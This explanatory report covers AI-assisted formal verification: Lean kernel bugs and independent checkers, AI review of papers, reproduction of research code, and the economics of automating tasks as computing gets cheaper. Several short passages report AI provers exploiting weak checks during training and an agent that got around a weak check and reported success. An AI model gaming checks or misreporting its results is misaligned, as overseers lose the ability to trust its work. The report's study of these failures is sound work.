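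The program turned out to be less reliable than the logic. On 22 July 2026, Lean released a fix for a kernel bug that Patrick Hulin had found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol (Lean, 2026). Three days later, Ramana Kumar published what looked like a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI assistance. The conjecture is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and triple it and add 1 when it is odd. Nobody has found a counterexample.

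In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, Leonardo de Moura (2026), who created Lean, explains the error. The kernel failed to check part of the input for one unusual kind of definition, and Kumar's code put an invalid expression in that part. An ordinary proof could not have done this by accident, because Lean's other software would have caught the expression before it reached the kernel. Kumar's code sent it to the kernel directly. The developers had a fix an hour after Kiran Gopinathan reported the bug.

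Independent kernels are supposed to catch such errors, but nanoda, the main one, had also accepted the false disproof. The version in use was a week old and had an unrelated bug, which its developer had already fixed. That version accepted the expression that Lean's kernel failed to inspect. Kumar thinks this overlap was a coincidence but can't rule out that the model had seen the report of nanoda's bug. Another checker, lean4lean, had the same bug as the official kernel because its code for these definitions was ported from it.

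Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, took this as a reason to doubt the whole approach. He knew of no independent checker that had caught an error missed by a proof assistant's own kernel. He added that Isabelle, which he helped create, has had soundness bugs too.

Two days later de Moura had some evidence that a second kernel does help. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI had used an AI system specialized in cybersecurity to look for more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and nanoda caught every one the system found. But these were deliberate searches for bugs, so they don't show that a second kernel has ever stopped a false result that somebody believed. The protection is also weaker against an attacker than against accidents. If two kernels each accepted one false proof in a million, at random and independently, both would accept only one in a trillion, but an attacker can search for a proof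 that both accept.

By October, Lean had a stronger defence. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes a command that rechecks a project with four additional kernels. One of them, con-leche, comes with a formal proof that anything it accepts is consistent, assuming that set theory is. Claude wrote both the program and the proof, closely supervised by Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers. A compiler bug could still make con-leche go wrong, so Breitner also used AI to translate it into another programming language, Rust, and to verify the translation.

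This extra protection takes very little computing time. Con-leche checks all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds on eight processor threads. But the method doesn't yet scale to the largest projects. One repository already has more than 50 million lines, and de Moura says external kernels will need a way to recheck only the parts that have changed.

In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) reports that Lean users used con-leche in November to check the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A public collection now has 36 checkers for Lean. Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to. But provers have exploited weaker checks during training, as in the early version of NanoProof, so using several kernels is a sensible precaution.

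### How to check what a statement means

Checking a proof with more kernels cannot reveal that its formal statement is unfaithful, so developers have looked for other ways to find out. The one that takes the least work is to have a model compare the English theorem with the Lean statement in small pieces. In AIPROVER, Jana and colleagues ask the model to go through the English clause by clause and find the part of the Lean statement that expresses each object, hypothesis, quantifier and conclusion. The model then works in the other direction, looking for anything in the Lean statement that the English doesn't contain. This second pass would reveal the added hypotheses in the numerical analysis project.

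Bai and colleagues have a separate agent make the comparison. If it finds a difference, another agent repairs the statement and sends it back, and this repeats until the checker finds no difference. The statement then stays fixed while other agents try to prove it, unless they discover a gap. This prevents a prover from making its task easier by changing the theorem. The experts who read the results still had to correct 4.3% of the items.

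Whether to pay an expert to read a statement depends on how many errors remain. In the invented example at the start, reading a statement cost $60. If 31% of statements need correction, as in *FormalTCS*, and the reader finds every mistake, the reading is worth its price when an unfaithful statement would cause a loss of more than about $194. At 4.3%, the loss would have to exceed about $1,400. These figures illustrate how a good automatic check could make expert reading unnecessary for results of minor importance, but they don't measure how much automatic comparison helps, because the two error rates come from different kinds of text.

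Only the author can answer some questions about a paper. A sentence may have two reasonable meanings, and a false theorem may have several possible repairs. The repair that changes the logic least might give up the part of the result that the author cares about most. *PaperFormalizer* (2026) describes a system that consults the author in these cases. Before the system writes any Lean, one agent splits the paper into separate statements, and another checks whether each is clear and correct. If the context settles an unclear meaning, the second agent records its interpretation for the author to review. Otherwise, it stops and asks. The author must also approve any repair that would substantially change a main result.

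The system's developers tried it on three of their own papers. One estimates the effect of a treatment under extreme conditions, and five of its seven results were false as printed. The proof of a central formula relied on an unstated assumption. A reviewing agent constructed an example in which the true effect is 3/4 and the formula gives 3/2. The authors kept the formula and added the missing conditions. The system also recorded 94 interpretations and raised four questions that only the authors could answer, including whether a constant may depend on the sample size.

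A completely faithful translation would have been impossible to prove here. The finished Lean code, about 26,000 lines, supports the revised paper, not the original.

In one of the other two papers, all 12 results were correct as printed, while in the other, 15 of the 29 needed revision. Across the three papers, 20 of 48 results (42%) had to change. Three papers from one group are too few to estimate an error rate for published mathematics. Authors can also wait to review the system's decisions until it has made them all, but the developers recommend this only for a first pass.

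## 2025 and 2026: checking claims outside pure mathematics

A proof assistant can check a claim only if someone can write it as a formal statement. Outside pure mathematics, that is often possible for only part of the work. An economics paper might contain a theorem about auctions, an estimate from sales data, and a claim that real bidders behave as the theorem assumes. Lean can check the theorem, and an agent with the data can recalculate the estimate. The claim about bidders needs evidence from outside the paper.

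### Theorems in economics and physics

Theorems are the easiest part of an applied paper to check, because Lean's kernel checks proofs the same way in every subject. *ECONCSLIB* (Garg, 2026) describes a Lean library for economics and computation, a field that studies auctions, voting and matching markets. By July 2026, OpenAI's Codex agent had formalized 20 papers in full and four in part, in 986,391 lines of Lean code, none of which Garg wrote. Fourteen of the 20 papers are Garg's own, and the other six are well-known works such as David Gale and Lloyd Shapley's 1962 paper on stable matching.

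The agent first extracts every definition and theorem from a paper and maps which depend on which. It puts formal versions of the paper's statements, without proofs, in one short file for people to check. As in Szegedy's plan, models translate each formal statement back into ordinary mathematics and compare the result with the original. The agent then proves the statements, moves results that other papers might need into a shared library, and writes a report that lists any added assumptions and departures from the published proofs.

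None of the papers had a fatal mistake, but Garg found small errors, unstated assumptions, and true theorems with wrong proofs. The agent found correct proofs for those theorems. One of the gaps was in a paper on rating systems, where a strict inequality holds only if certain probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. In the past, hardly anyone would have noticed such gaps. Garg now wonders whether each one calls for a published correction, which could produce an overwhelming number of errata.

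People have checked few of the translations so far. Codex both writes and judges the translations, so the judge may share the translator's misunderstandings. Garg looked at the Lean definition of Thompson sampling, a standard method of choosing between uncertain options, and couldn't tell whether it was right.

At list prices, the first 13 papers and about five unfinished ones cost $16,416, or between $900 and $1,300 a paper. On a $200 monthly subscription, a paper uses about a week's allowance, worth around $50. Neither figure includes the time an expert spends reading the statements.

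In physics, formalization has exposed a more serious error. Tooby-Smith (2026), in *Formalizing the stability of the two Higgs doublet model potential into Lean*, set out to add a standard 2006 paper to Physlib (formerly PhysLean), a community library of physics in Lean. The 2006 paper concerns an extension of the Standard Model of particle physics with two Higgs doublets instead of one. It gives a test for whether the model's potential energy has a lower limit, which a stable model needs.

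The energy has the form

V = K·J₂ + K²·J₄

where K measures the size of the fields, and J₂ and J₄ depend only on their direction. If J₂ is negative and J₄ is positive, the lowest energy in that direction is −J₂²/(4J₄), which is finite. The 2006 test in effect confirmed that every direction has a lowest energy. But the lowest energies of different directions may themselves have no limit.

For example, suppose that at a small distance t from some direction, J₂ is about −t and J₄ is about t⁴. The lowest energy there is about −1/(4t²), which is −25 when t is 0.1 and −2,500 when t is 0.01. At t = 0 both terms vanish and the energy is 0. The model is unstable because the lowest energy falls without limit as t approaches 0, even though every direction passes the test.

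Working mostly without AI, Tooby-Smith constructed an explicit case that passes the test but is unstable, and proved this in Lean, so the paper's main theorem is false. The effect on later work is probably small, because the test fails only on the border between stable and unstable models, and many physicists use a simpler criterion that the error doesn't affect. Still, this was one of the first physics research papers anyone had tried to formalize, and Tooby-Smith had chosen it partly because an error seemed unlikely. One paper is too few to estimate an error rate, but this early result is worrying.

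### Software

A theorem can also be about a program. As with seL4, the proof shows that the code always follows its specification. For example, the specification for a function that returns the largest number in a list might assume that the list isn't empty and require that no number in the list exceeds the result. The code goes through the list and stores the largest number so far.

The proof uses a fact that stays true throughout the loop, which is that after the code has read i numbers, the stored value is at least as large as each of them. This is true after the first number, because the code stores it. If it is true after i numbers, it is also true after i + 1, because the code replaces the stored value whenever the next number is larger. At the end of the list, this fact is the same as the requirement.

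This specification is incomplete, though, because a function that ignores the list and always returns the largest number the computer can store would also satisfy it. It should also require that the result be in the list. This kind of omission is the software version of an unfaithful theorem statement, and proving the code correct can't reveal it.

Agents have become much better at writing the proofs. In 2025 a researcher at Galois, a software company, had Claude Code formalize an old paper on reasoning about parallel programs. Galois' *Claude Can (Sometimes) Prove It* reports that the agent got about halfway, in 2,535 lines, and was probably slower than an expert working by hand. It could usually fix errors that Lean reported. The serious mistakes were a few conceptual ones that caused no error message, because the agent wrote them into its comments and then relied on them.

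By July 2026, Claude Code had outperformed purpose-built systems at proving software correct in Rocq, despite having no specialization in theorem proving, according to *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026). *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (2026) describes many Claude Code agents working in parallel to verify the whole kernel of xv6, a small operating system that universities use for teaching. Each function has its own specification, which an agent may get wrong. If a specification is too weak for the functions that rely on it, their proofs should fail, and so should the proof of the top-level theorem. People can therefore concentrate on reading that theorem.

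Computing now costs very little for small programs. *SpecAgent* (2026) reports an average of $0.62, 99 model calls and 28 minutes per C program. It contrasts this with a program for reading security certificates that took five months to verify by hand, although the programs it tested may have been much simpler. The $0.62 is an average over all the programs attempted, so the cost per successful verification is higher if some runs fail.

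*The Prover Is the Judge* (2026) estimates more broadly that the cost of this kind of assurance has fallen by a factor of roughly 20 to 40. It bases this on security software that agents wrote and proved correct in the language Ada/SPARK. If the same saving applied to seL4, each bug the proof uncovered would cost $700 to $1,400 instead of $28,000. At that price, verification would start to make sense for ordinary commercial software.

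As proofs take less work to produce, gaps in the specification matter more. In the same project, one encoder worked for only one set of parameters and one key calculation had values in the wrong order, yet both passed every proof. An agent also got around a weak check and reported success. In *Vero* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write both the code and the Lean proofs for whole projects, agents could avoid a difficult algorithm by writing a simpler one that met the same specification. This shortcut is sensible if the specification covers everything users need, but a specification might omit speed, for instance.

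Most existing software is also written in languages that are hard to verify. *Neuro-Formal Verification* (2026) points out that even C has no single verifier that covers the whole language. The developers of one tool for checking device drivers spent decades maintaining a model of the surrounding operating system. Most programmers therefore still rely on testing and code review.

### Papers that no kernel can check

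An empirical paper usually has no formal statement to prove, but a language model can review it as a referee would and flag possible errors. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) describes a study in which 45 scientists judged AI reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. In one review, a model flagged a physiologically impossible number, which appeared because the paper's authors had reported their figures in the wrong order.

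Recall is the share of real errors that a model finds, and precision is the share of its flags that are real errors. Measuring recall requires papers with known errors.

Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, assembled SPOT, a set of 83 papers from ten fields with 91 errors that the papers' authors had acknowledged. The best model tested, OpenAI's o3, found about a fifth of the errors, and only one in 16 of its flags matched a known error. They counted every other flag as false, so the true precision may be somewhat higher.

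In late 2025, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues ran a checker based on GPT-5 on 2,500 published AI papers (*To Err Is Human*, 2025). The first pass flagged objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas and mismatched numbers, and the second removed doubtful flags, leaving an average of 4.7 per paper. The researchers examined 316 flags, confirmed 263 and judged 86 of those substantive. In one paper, a single mistake in probability theory invalidated three of the four main theoretical results. Some false alarms came from errors in text extraction, such as a lost square root sign.

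To measure recall, Bianchi and colleagues planted 90 mistakes in copies of their own papers. Later studies did the same in other fields. *Benchmarking Agentic Review Systems* (Nguyen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) covered eight subjects, from econometrics to genomics. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (Litvak, 2026) used ten psychology papers, and *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues, 2026) used 15 papers in astrophysics and 15 in machine learning.

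*Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool* (Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues, 2026) tests the tool on the 29 real errors in SPOT that concern proofs and equations in mathematics and computer science. The tool divides a paper into segments, uses more computing on the difficult ones and combines the reports. It found 26 of the errors, while a single request to the same model found 16.

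The table gives the system with the highest recall in each test.

| Study | Known errors | Recall | False alarms, as a share of flags | Price per paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Son and colleagues | 91 acknowledged, ten fields | 21.1% | Up to 93.9% | – |
| Bianchi and colleagues | 90 planted, AI | 60.0% | 16.8% | Under $0.50 |
| Jayaram and colleagues | 29 acknowledged, mathematics and computer science | 89.7% | – | – |
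| Nguyen and colleagues | Planted, eight subjects | 71.6% | – | – |
| Litvak | 100 planted, psychology | 71% | – | $0.30 |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 177 planted, astrophysics | 70.6% | 2.8% | – |
| Zubeldia and colleagues | 180 planted, machine learning | 81.1% | 13.0% | – |

The low rates in the last two rows include only flags that a panel of AI judges and automatic checks found clearly false. Flags about mathematics were much less reliable. Across the leading systems, 30% of these flags were false in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning.

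Different models find different errors, so combining them helps. Together, Litvak's systems caught 93 of the 100 errors, and the seven they missed were all omissions. For example, one paper was missing its statement that the authors had reported every measure and exclusion, and no system flagged the omission.

Giving a model tools doesn't guarantee it will use them. In Zubeldia and colleagues' test, Claude Code could download the works a paper cited, but it never did. A system that had to retrieve them found 46.7% of the false claims about cited work in astrophysics, and no other system found more than 26.7%.

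Tools that score well on planted errors may not do as well on natural ones. *sciwrite-lint* (2026), a tool that checks references and other details, found 67 of 68 planted errors without a false alarm. When its developers had an AI judge 379 of its findings on real papers, the AI rated 14% true, 60% false and the rest uncertain. The developers have since changed how the tool matches references. Toda (2026), in *Can AI Refute Economic Theory?*, asked several models to check four published papers with known errors, and none located a true error without substantial human guidance.

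Newer models may do much better. Гоменюк (2026), in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*, reports that Claude Opus 5.5 scored 99% at finding methodological errors in clinical studies and that language models did better than people.

Human referees also miss a lot. Several leading economics journals are trying Refine, a commercial checker that cost Litvak about $50 a paper. Marginal Revolution's *Is AI currently helping economic research?* (2026) quotes one of Refine's creators, who has an obvious interest in promoting it, as saying that it finds problems in at least a third of papers that referees at top journals have already reviewed. King and Worthington (2026), in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, found AI reviews better than those of well-paid experts on every measure they could construct, though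 a better review can still miss an error.

### False alarms and clean reports

Google's trial with authors shows that these tools are useful but also create work. Before the 2026 deadlines of two conferences, STOC in theoretical computer science and ICML in machine learning, an earlier version of the tool reviewed more than 4,700 submissions. In surveys, 11.6% of the 124 STOC respondents and 35.4% of the 733 ICML respondents said it had found significant theoretical errors that took more than an hour to fix. But only 55.8% of the STOC respondents called the feedback mostly or entirely factual, and some authors reported that the tool had rejected valid proofs.

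An invented example shows how much time false alarms can take. Suppose 1,000 authors each run a checker on a paper, and 6% of the papers contain one major error. The checker finds 60% of these errors and raises one false alarm per paper, which is about what Bianchi and colleagues observed. An author takes 15 minutes to check each flag. The second column repeats the calculation for papers with fewer errors.

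| | 6% of papers have a major error | 1.5% of papers have a major error |
|---|---|---|
| Major errors | 60 | 15 |
| Errors found | 36 | 9 |
| False alarms | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Authors' time | 259 hours | 252 hours |
| Time per error found | 7.2 hours | 28 hours |
| Errors missed | 24 | 6 |

At $200 an hour, the authors' time costs about $1,440 per error found in the first case and $5,600 in the second. Running the checker at $0.50 a paper costs $500 in total, about 1% of the value of the authors' time, so reducing false alarms would save much more than cheaper computing.

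Proofs and Prompts' *AI reviews are the new normal* (2026) describes how GPT-6.1 Sol looked for counterexamples to the main theorems of 656 mathematics papers posted between January 2025 and July 2026. It reported major errors in about 6% of them, but in only two of 137 papers (1.5%) from August and September 2026. Tim Gehrunger, one of the researchers, thinks that authors had probably begun to run AI checks before posting. Another possible explanation is that errors in AI-written arguments are harder for a model to find. If the newer papers do contain fewer errors, a checker that raises as many false alarms as before will take up more of an author's time for each error it finds.

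The effect is stronger when errors are even rarer. *HALLMARK* (2026), a study of tools that detect fabricated citations, calculates that if 2% of citations are fabricated, more than 95% of the flags from some tools would be false alarms. Even a tool that caught 90% of the fabrications and wrongly flagged only 10% of the genuine citations would raise 98 false alarms for every 18 fabrications it caught.

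Running a checker repeatedly has the same problem. Jayaram and colleagues describe a model that flags ten issues per run, with a 10% chance that the critical error is among them. Ten runs produce about 100 flags, and if the runs are independent, there is still a 35% chance that none of the flags is the critical error. Repeated attempts work much better in theorem proving, where Lean rejects invalid proofs.

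A mistake flagged by AI is easier to confirm if the model also gives proof. If the proof is a counterexample, an author can often test it by putting it into the theorem, without following the model's reasoning. In *Could AI help correct the mathematical literature?*, Castillo-Ramirez (2026) used AI to check a few dozen published papers. It flagged mistakes in five of them, and the mistakes were all real. One was in a paper that Castillo-Ramirez had co-written in 2023.

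When a checker finds nothing, the author learns much less. In the first column of the table, an author who has checked every flag and found no major error still has a 2.5% chance of having one (24 of the remaining 964 papers). That is lower than 6%, but the argument remains unverified. As Garg points out, a language model can find errors, but its failure to find one isn't enough evidence that a proof is correct. When a sound kernel accepts a proof, however, the conclusion does follow from the stated assumptions.

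### Rerunning the data and code

If a result comes from data, an agent can repeat the calculation. *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026) tested Claude Code and Codex on 221 tasks from four disciplines, using the studies' original materials. Some of the results can't be reproduced because data are missing, so an agent can't succeed by always reporting a match. Both agents reproduced a large share of the findings, and Claude Code did substantially better than Codex.

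A harder test is to withhold the original code. In *Read the Paper, Write the Code* (2026), agents had only each paper's text and data and had to write the analysis themselves. They still recovered a large share of the published results. This can reveal more than rerunning the original code, because a mismatch may mean that the original code did not do what the paper describes. It may also mean that the description was too vague to follow, which the study identifies as an important bottleneck.

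A reproducible result can still be wrong, because code that drops the wrong rows from a table will drop them on every run. Torres (2026), in *No. 034*, reports on a World Bank team's account of an audit of 110 published articles in economics and political science. The results of 85% were computationally reproducible, but 26 articles had substantive coding errors. About 17 articles failed to reproduce, so at least nine of those with errors must have reproduced successfully. The World Bank team has released instructions that let an agent review research code for more than 60 kinds of problem.

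Even correct code can't show whether the people in a survey were typical or told the truth. Finding out usually means collecting new data. A model can suggest a hypothesis for a few cents, but testing it may take a laboratory, a group of patients or a season of fieldwork, and cheaper computing does little to reduce those costs. As the earlier stages of research get easier, testing is therefore likely to become the bottleneck.

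## 2018 to 2026: how computing costs decide which knowledge tasks are automated

Cheaper computing leads to more automation only where computing is a large part of what a task costs. Economists had a method for analysing this, based on single tasks instead of whole jobs, well before language models were useful.

### The rule for a single task

In *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (1998), Joseph Zeira described production as a set of tasks, some of which a machine can do in place of a worker. A firm buys the machine if it does the task for less than a worker would, so the same machine may be worth buying in a high-wage country but not in a low-wage one, as with the spinning jenny. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo extended this kind of model in *The Race between Man and Machine* (2018). In their version, people have a bigger advantage over machines in some tasks than in others, and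 new tasks appear that only people can do at first.

Let w be the cost of an hour of a person's work, r the price of an hour of computing, and k the hours of computing it takes to match an hour of the person's work. The machine is cheaper when

rk < w

or, dividing by r, when k < w/r. Suppose a worker costs $40 an hour and computing costs $2, so w/r is 20. A task with a k of 5 goes to the machine, and a task with a k of 100 stays with the worker. If the price of computing drops to 20 cents, w/r rises to 200 and the machine gets both. Machines therefore take over tasks in order of k, starting with the lowest.

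If nobody knows how to make a machine do a task, k is infinite and cheaper computing makes no difference. The rule also leaves out the costs of failed attempts, review and errors, which the cost threshold includes. It leaves out the cost of setting the machine up as well, which was the main obstacle in the first large study of which AI systems were worth building.

### The computer vision study

Earlier studies had estimated how many tasks AI might be able to do, which economists call exposure, but not whether anyone would pay to automate them. Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) included the costs of automation in *Beyond AI Exposure*. They studied computer vision, software that interprets images, because researchers already had good models of its costs.

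The researchers searched a US government database of almost 20,000 work tasks and manually identified 420 that depend on looking at something, such as examining a tray to see if an item is missing. They asked people familiar with each job how accurate a system would have to be to replace a person, and estimated the cost of the data and computing needed to reach that accuracy. They added $1,765,000 for engineers to build and install the system and $242,840 a year to maintain it over a five-year life, then compared the total with what firms of different sizes pay people to do the task.

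One of the study's examples is a bakery with five bakers, each earning $48,000 a year and spending about 6% of the job checking ingredients. The checking costs the bakery about $14,000 a year, far less than a vision system would. On the same figures, the system would break even at roughly 220 bakers, excluding data costs. At the study's 5% discount rate, a dollar a year for five years is worth $4.55 today, so the engineering costs about $2.87 million and each baker's checking about $13,100 over that period.

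Computing is a tiny part of the system's cost. By the study's formula, running it would cost at most $48 per baker per year, one-sixtieth of the $2,880 of labour it would replace. The bakery still shouldn't buy the system, because its other costs outweigh the savings.

Svanberg and colleagues found that, across the economy, firms would profit from automating tasks that account for only 23% of the pay for vision work. Even with free data, free computing and just a small engineering team, the share would have been 49%. The number of firms using the same system mattered far more. If one system could do a given task for the whole country, the share would have been 88%.

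The assumption that every firm pays for its own system has become less realistic, at least for text. A language model is close to the shared system in the 88% case, because its developer trains it once and sells access to all its customers by the token. *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* (Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues, 2026), from the same MIT research group, tested 41 existing language models on about 12,000 examples of text-based work. People with experience of the job judged 60% of the answers good enough to use without edits. The best models' success rate on tasks that take a person an hour and a half rose from about 60% in mid-2024 to over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

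The group returned to computer vision in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026), using a new method that lets a firm automate part of a task and leave the rest to people. They found that 10.8% of the pay for vision work was worth automating if each firm built its own systems. Most of that was partial automation, because accuracy gets more expensive as it rises. For a simple yes-or-no judgement, a small system replaced 80.4% of the work. A system with four times the data, five times the training steps and a model 20 times the size replaced 91.1%.

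Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the cheapest option in the long run, not just a stage on the way to full automation. Their figures support this only for firms that build their own systems. When all firms share a system, 99.6% of the pay is worth automating, and full automation accounts for 95.8%.

### Falling prices and rising bills

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a given benchmark score with an AI model fell by a factor of five to ten a year between April 2024 and November 2025. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the price per token, which includes the cost of long answers that a comparison of token prices alone would miss. An earlier estimate from the research group Epoch AI, based on token prices, was a factor of between ten and 1,000 a year.

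On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the yearly fall breaks down as

1.43 × 3.22 × 1.15 ≈ 5.3

The price of a given level of AI ability has fallen because of cheaper chips, better algorithms and stronger competition between sellers. Better algorithms contribute the most, but the estimate of their contribution is uncertain. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), which still used that estimate in October 2026, gives a range of 1.54 to 6.75. How fast the price falls also depends on the level of ability. On the same questions, the price of achieving the highest scores fell 31-fold a year, while the price of achieving the lowest fell only 1.7-fold. For software engineering, Gundlach and colleagues had too little data to rule out the possibility that the price hadn't fallen at all.

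The price of using a model hardly matters any more for small tasks. *Artificial Effort* (2026) tested models on the kind of work people do for pay in online experiments. The best models got 82.5% right for under 25 cents a task, and a cheaper one got 78% right for 3 cents. The best models cost up to 22 cents more per task and avoid 4.5 errors per hundred tasks, so they are worth using if an error costs more than about $4.90.

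But people don't keep buying the same level of ability. Gundlach and colleagues also found that the cost of running the best model on these benchmarks rose by a factor of three to 18 each year, because the best models grew larger and produced longer reasoning.

*Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, a December 2025 essay by Ord, compares the cost of AI agents with human pay. It uses a chart from METR, an organisation that measures agents by their time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that an agent completes half the time. Ord used the chart to estimate what agents cost per hour of human work replaced, and compared this with $120 an hour for a software engineer. GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks but $120 on two-hour tasks, and OpenAI's o3 cost $350 an hour at its limit of an hour and a half. If hourly costs keep rising with task length, agents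 will be able to do long tasks some time before anyone can afford to use them for those tasks.

The evidence for this is moderate at best, as Ord acknowledges. METR's prices for the OpenAI models were only estimates, and Ord suspects they were several times too high. The method also divides the maximum cost of an attempt by the length of a typical task, but many successful attempts cost much less than the maximum. The hourly rates are therefore better read as upper limits.

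### One task under both trends

Suppose a two-hour programming task costs $240 if a person does it. At Ord's figure for GPT-5, an attempt by the model also costs $240. If half of all attempts pass automatic tests, the model needs two attempts on average to produce one that passes. An engineer then reviews that one for half an hour, which costs $60. An accepted result therefore costs $240/0.5 + $60 = $540, so the person is cheaper. If the price of an attempt falls fivefold each year, the model becomes cheaper within a year.

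Suppose that after a year a new model can do six-hour tasks, also with a 50% pass rate, and that reviewing one takes an hour and a half. The table shows what happens if the new model's attempts cost three times or 18 times the original $240, and then get cheaper at the same rate.

| Cost of an accepted result | Two-hour task | Six-hour task, 3 times the spending | Six-hour task, 18 times the spending |
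|---|---|---|---|
| Done by a person | $240 | $720 | $720 |
| Machine, at the start | $540 | – | – |
| After one year | $156 | $1,620 | $8,820 |
| After two years | $79 | $468 | $1,908 |
| After three years | $64 | $238 | $526 |

Rising bills therefore delay automation without preventing it, as long as prices keep falling. If an attempt at first costs R times what a buyer can afford, and the price falls by a factor of g each year, the delay in years is

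log R/log g

In the last column, a buyer can afford $270 per attempt and the first attempts cost $4,320, so the ratio R is 16. The delay is 1.7 years if prices fall fivefold a year and 1.2 years if they fall tenfold. At the 1.7-fold annual rate for the lowest scores, it would be more than five years.

Cheaper computing can't reduce the cost of the engineer's review. In the table, that review accounts for $60 of the two-hour task's $64 cost after three years.

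### If computing power keeps growing

Some economists expect cheaper and more plentiful computing to overcome nearly all of these obstacles eventually. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AI will be able to do every kind of work given enough computing power, and that the supply of computing will grow without limit. Restrepo classes work as bottleneck work if the economy can't keep growing without more of it, as with producing energy or doing science. The rest is supplementary work, which Restrepo suggests may include the arts and hospitality.

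If only people did some of the bottleneck work, that work would hold back everything else as the rest of the economy grew, because the number of people is roughly fixed. The price of this work would rise until it paid to use computers for it. Restrepo concludes that all bottleneck work is eventually automated, although people may still do some of it alongside computers.

This puts a ceiling on wages. If replacing an hour of somebody's work takes ten hours of computing at $2 an hour, an employer who can buy that computing won't pay the person more than $20. Wages don't fall to zero, because computing is scarce and has other uses. But they stop rising with the economy. If K is the computing it would take to replace all human work and Q is the computing that exists, workers' share of total income can't exceed

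K/(Q + K)

The limit is one half when Q equals K and 1% when Q is 99 times K. Workers could still earn more than they do today, and Restrepo expects that on average they would.

Some supplementary work might stay with people because they do it for less than the computing would cost. Fortune (2026) reported this as an argument that most human work won't be automated, which is a stronger claim than the paper proves.

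In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh model tasks that differ in how much computing they need. If there is a limit to how complex human tasks can get, machines can eventually do all of them and wages collapse. If there is no limit and enough tasks are extremely complex, people always have work and wages can keep rising.

Restrepo's argument is about the long run, and the paper's figures allow a rough estimate of how long that might be. The paper puts a human brain at 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and all the world's computers at about 10²¹, the equivalent of 1,000 to 100,000 brains. Matching eight billion people would require 80,000 to eight million times as much computing. If the total keeps growing a thousandfold every 18 years, roughly its pace since 2007, reaching that level would take about 30 to 40 years. This is a very crude estimate, since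 software can do many tasks with far less computing than a brain uses, and investment in AI chips may speed up the growth.

Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) published a reply to Restrepo, *Discussion*, in which they doubt that computing will keep growing like this. The price of a given level of performance from ordinary processors fell by 48% a year between 1994 and 2004, but by only 8% a year between 2008 and 2013. For AI chips, it has fallen by about 30% a year in the estimate that Gundlach and colleagues use. Better algorithms could make up for slower progress in chips. Thompson and colleagues credit algorithms with a 22,000-fold gain in language models between 2014 and 2023, compared with 45-fold from more efficient hardware.

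Algorithms may not keep improving if spending slows, however. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* cites an estimate that algorithms became 6,930 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Changes whose benefit depends on scale contributed a 2,700-fold gain, and all other changes contributed only 2.6-fold.

Thompson and colleagues also point out that people value some work because a person does it. For example, few fans would pay to watch a machine win a race, even if the machine cost little to run.

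### The cost of fitting AI into a firm

Thompson's group at MIT puts more weight on the cost of deployment, which Brookings, the American think tank, calls the last mile. Brookings reports that 80% of vision tasks are technically feasible to automate, but only 23%, measured by pay, are also cost-effective once a firm counts the cost of customizing the system.

Svanberg and colleagues describe a manufacturer that wanted software to recognise its own spare parts in customers' photographs. A general model is unlikely to have been trained on images of those parts, and a company may not want to share the data. Selling one shared system to thousands of firms is also slow and expensive. In the study's simulations, some vision tasks were still cheaper for people to do in 2042, even when the cost of a system halved every year.

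For text, the results from Mertens and colleagues weaken this argument, because ordinary models did most of the tasks acceptably without customization. But those tasks were already written out for the models. In a firm, somebody has to work out which tasks to hand over, find the right files, and give the model access to them. This work costs money, though probably much less than the $1.8 million it took to build a vision system.

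Agents can do some of the adaptation that deployment requires, as they did when they wrote the missing definitions for formal proofs. Deployment costs therefore seem most likely to slow automation where the work depends on private data or physical equipment, or where each firm needs something different. They seem less likely to delay the automation of work that someone can send to a freelancer as a description and some files.

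### When checking costs more than doing

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, think the lasting limit is the cost of verification. They argue that the cost of automating a task falls exponentially with computing and accumulated knowledge, while the cost of checking the result depends on human time and experience, which don't get cheaper. AI can therefore produce more and more work that looks right but that nobody can afford to check. They expect the profits to go to those who can establish what is true or insure customers against mistakes.

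Mertens and colleagues found that the failure rate halves every 2.2 to 2.8 years. If prices fall fivefold a year, computing gets more than 50 times cheaper in two and a half years, while the failure rate only halves. Review time then limits the savings however good the model is, as it does with the GDPval office tasks.

Catalini and colleagues warn that using AI to check AI creates false confidence, because both systems may miss the same errors. The shared bug in Lean's kernels is an example. The overlap is only partial, though, since Litvak's AI reviewers found more errors together than the best one did alone.

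People can also check a sample. If an expert reads 300 results chosen at random and finds no errors, the expert can be about 95% confident that the true error rate is below 1%, since 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.05. At $60 a reading, this costs $18,000, or 18 cents per result in a batch of 100,000. An insurer could then cover a $1,000 loss per error for about $10 a result, much less than the $60 cost of reading it.

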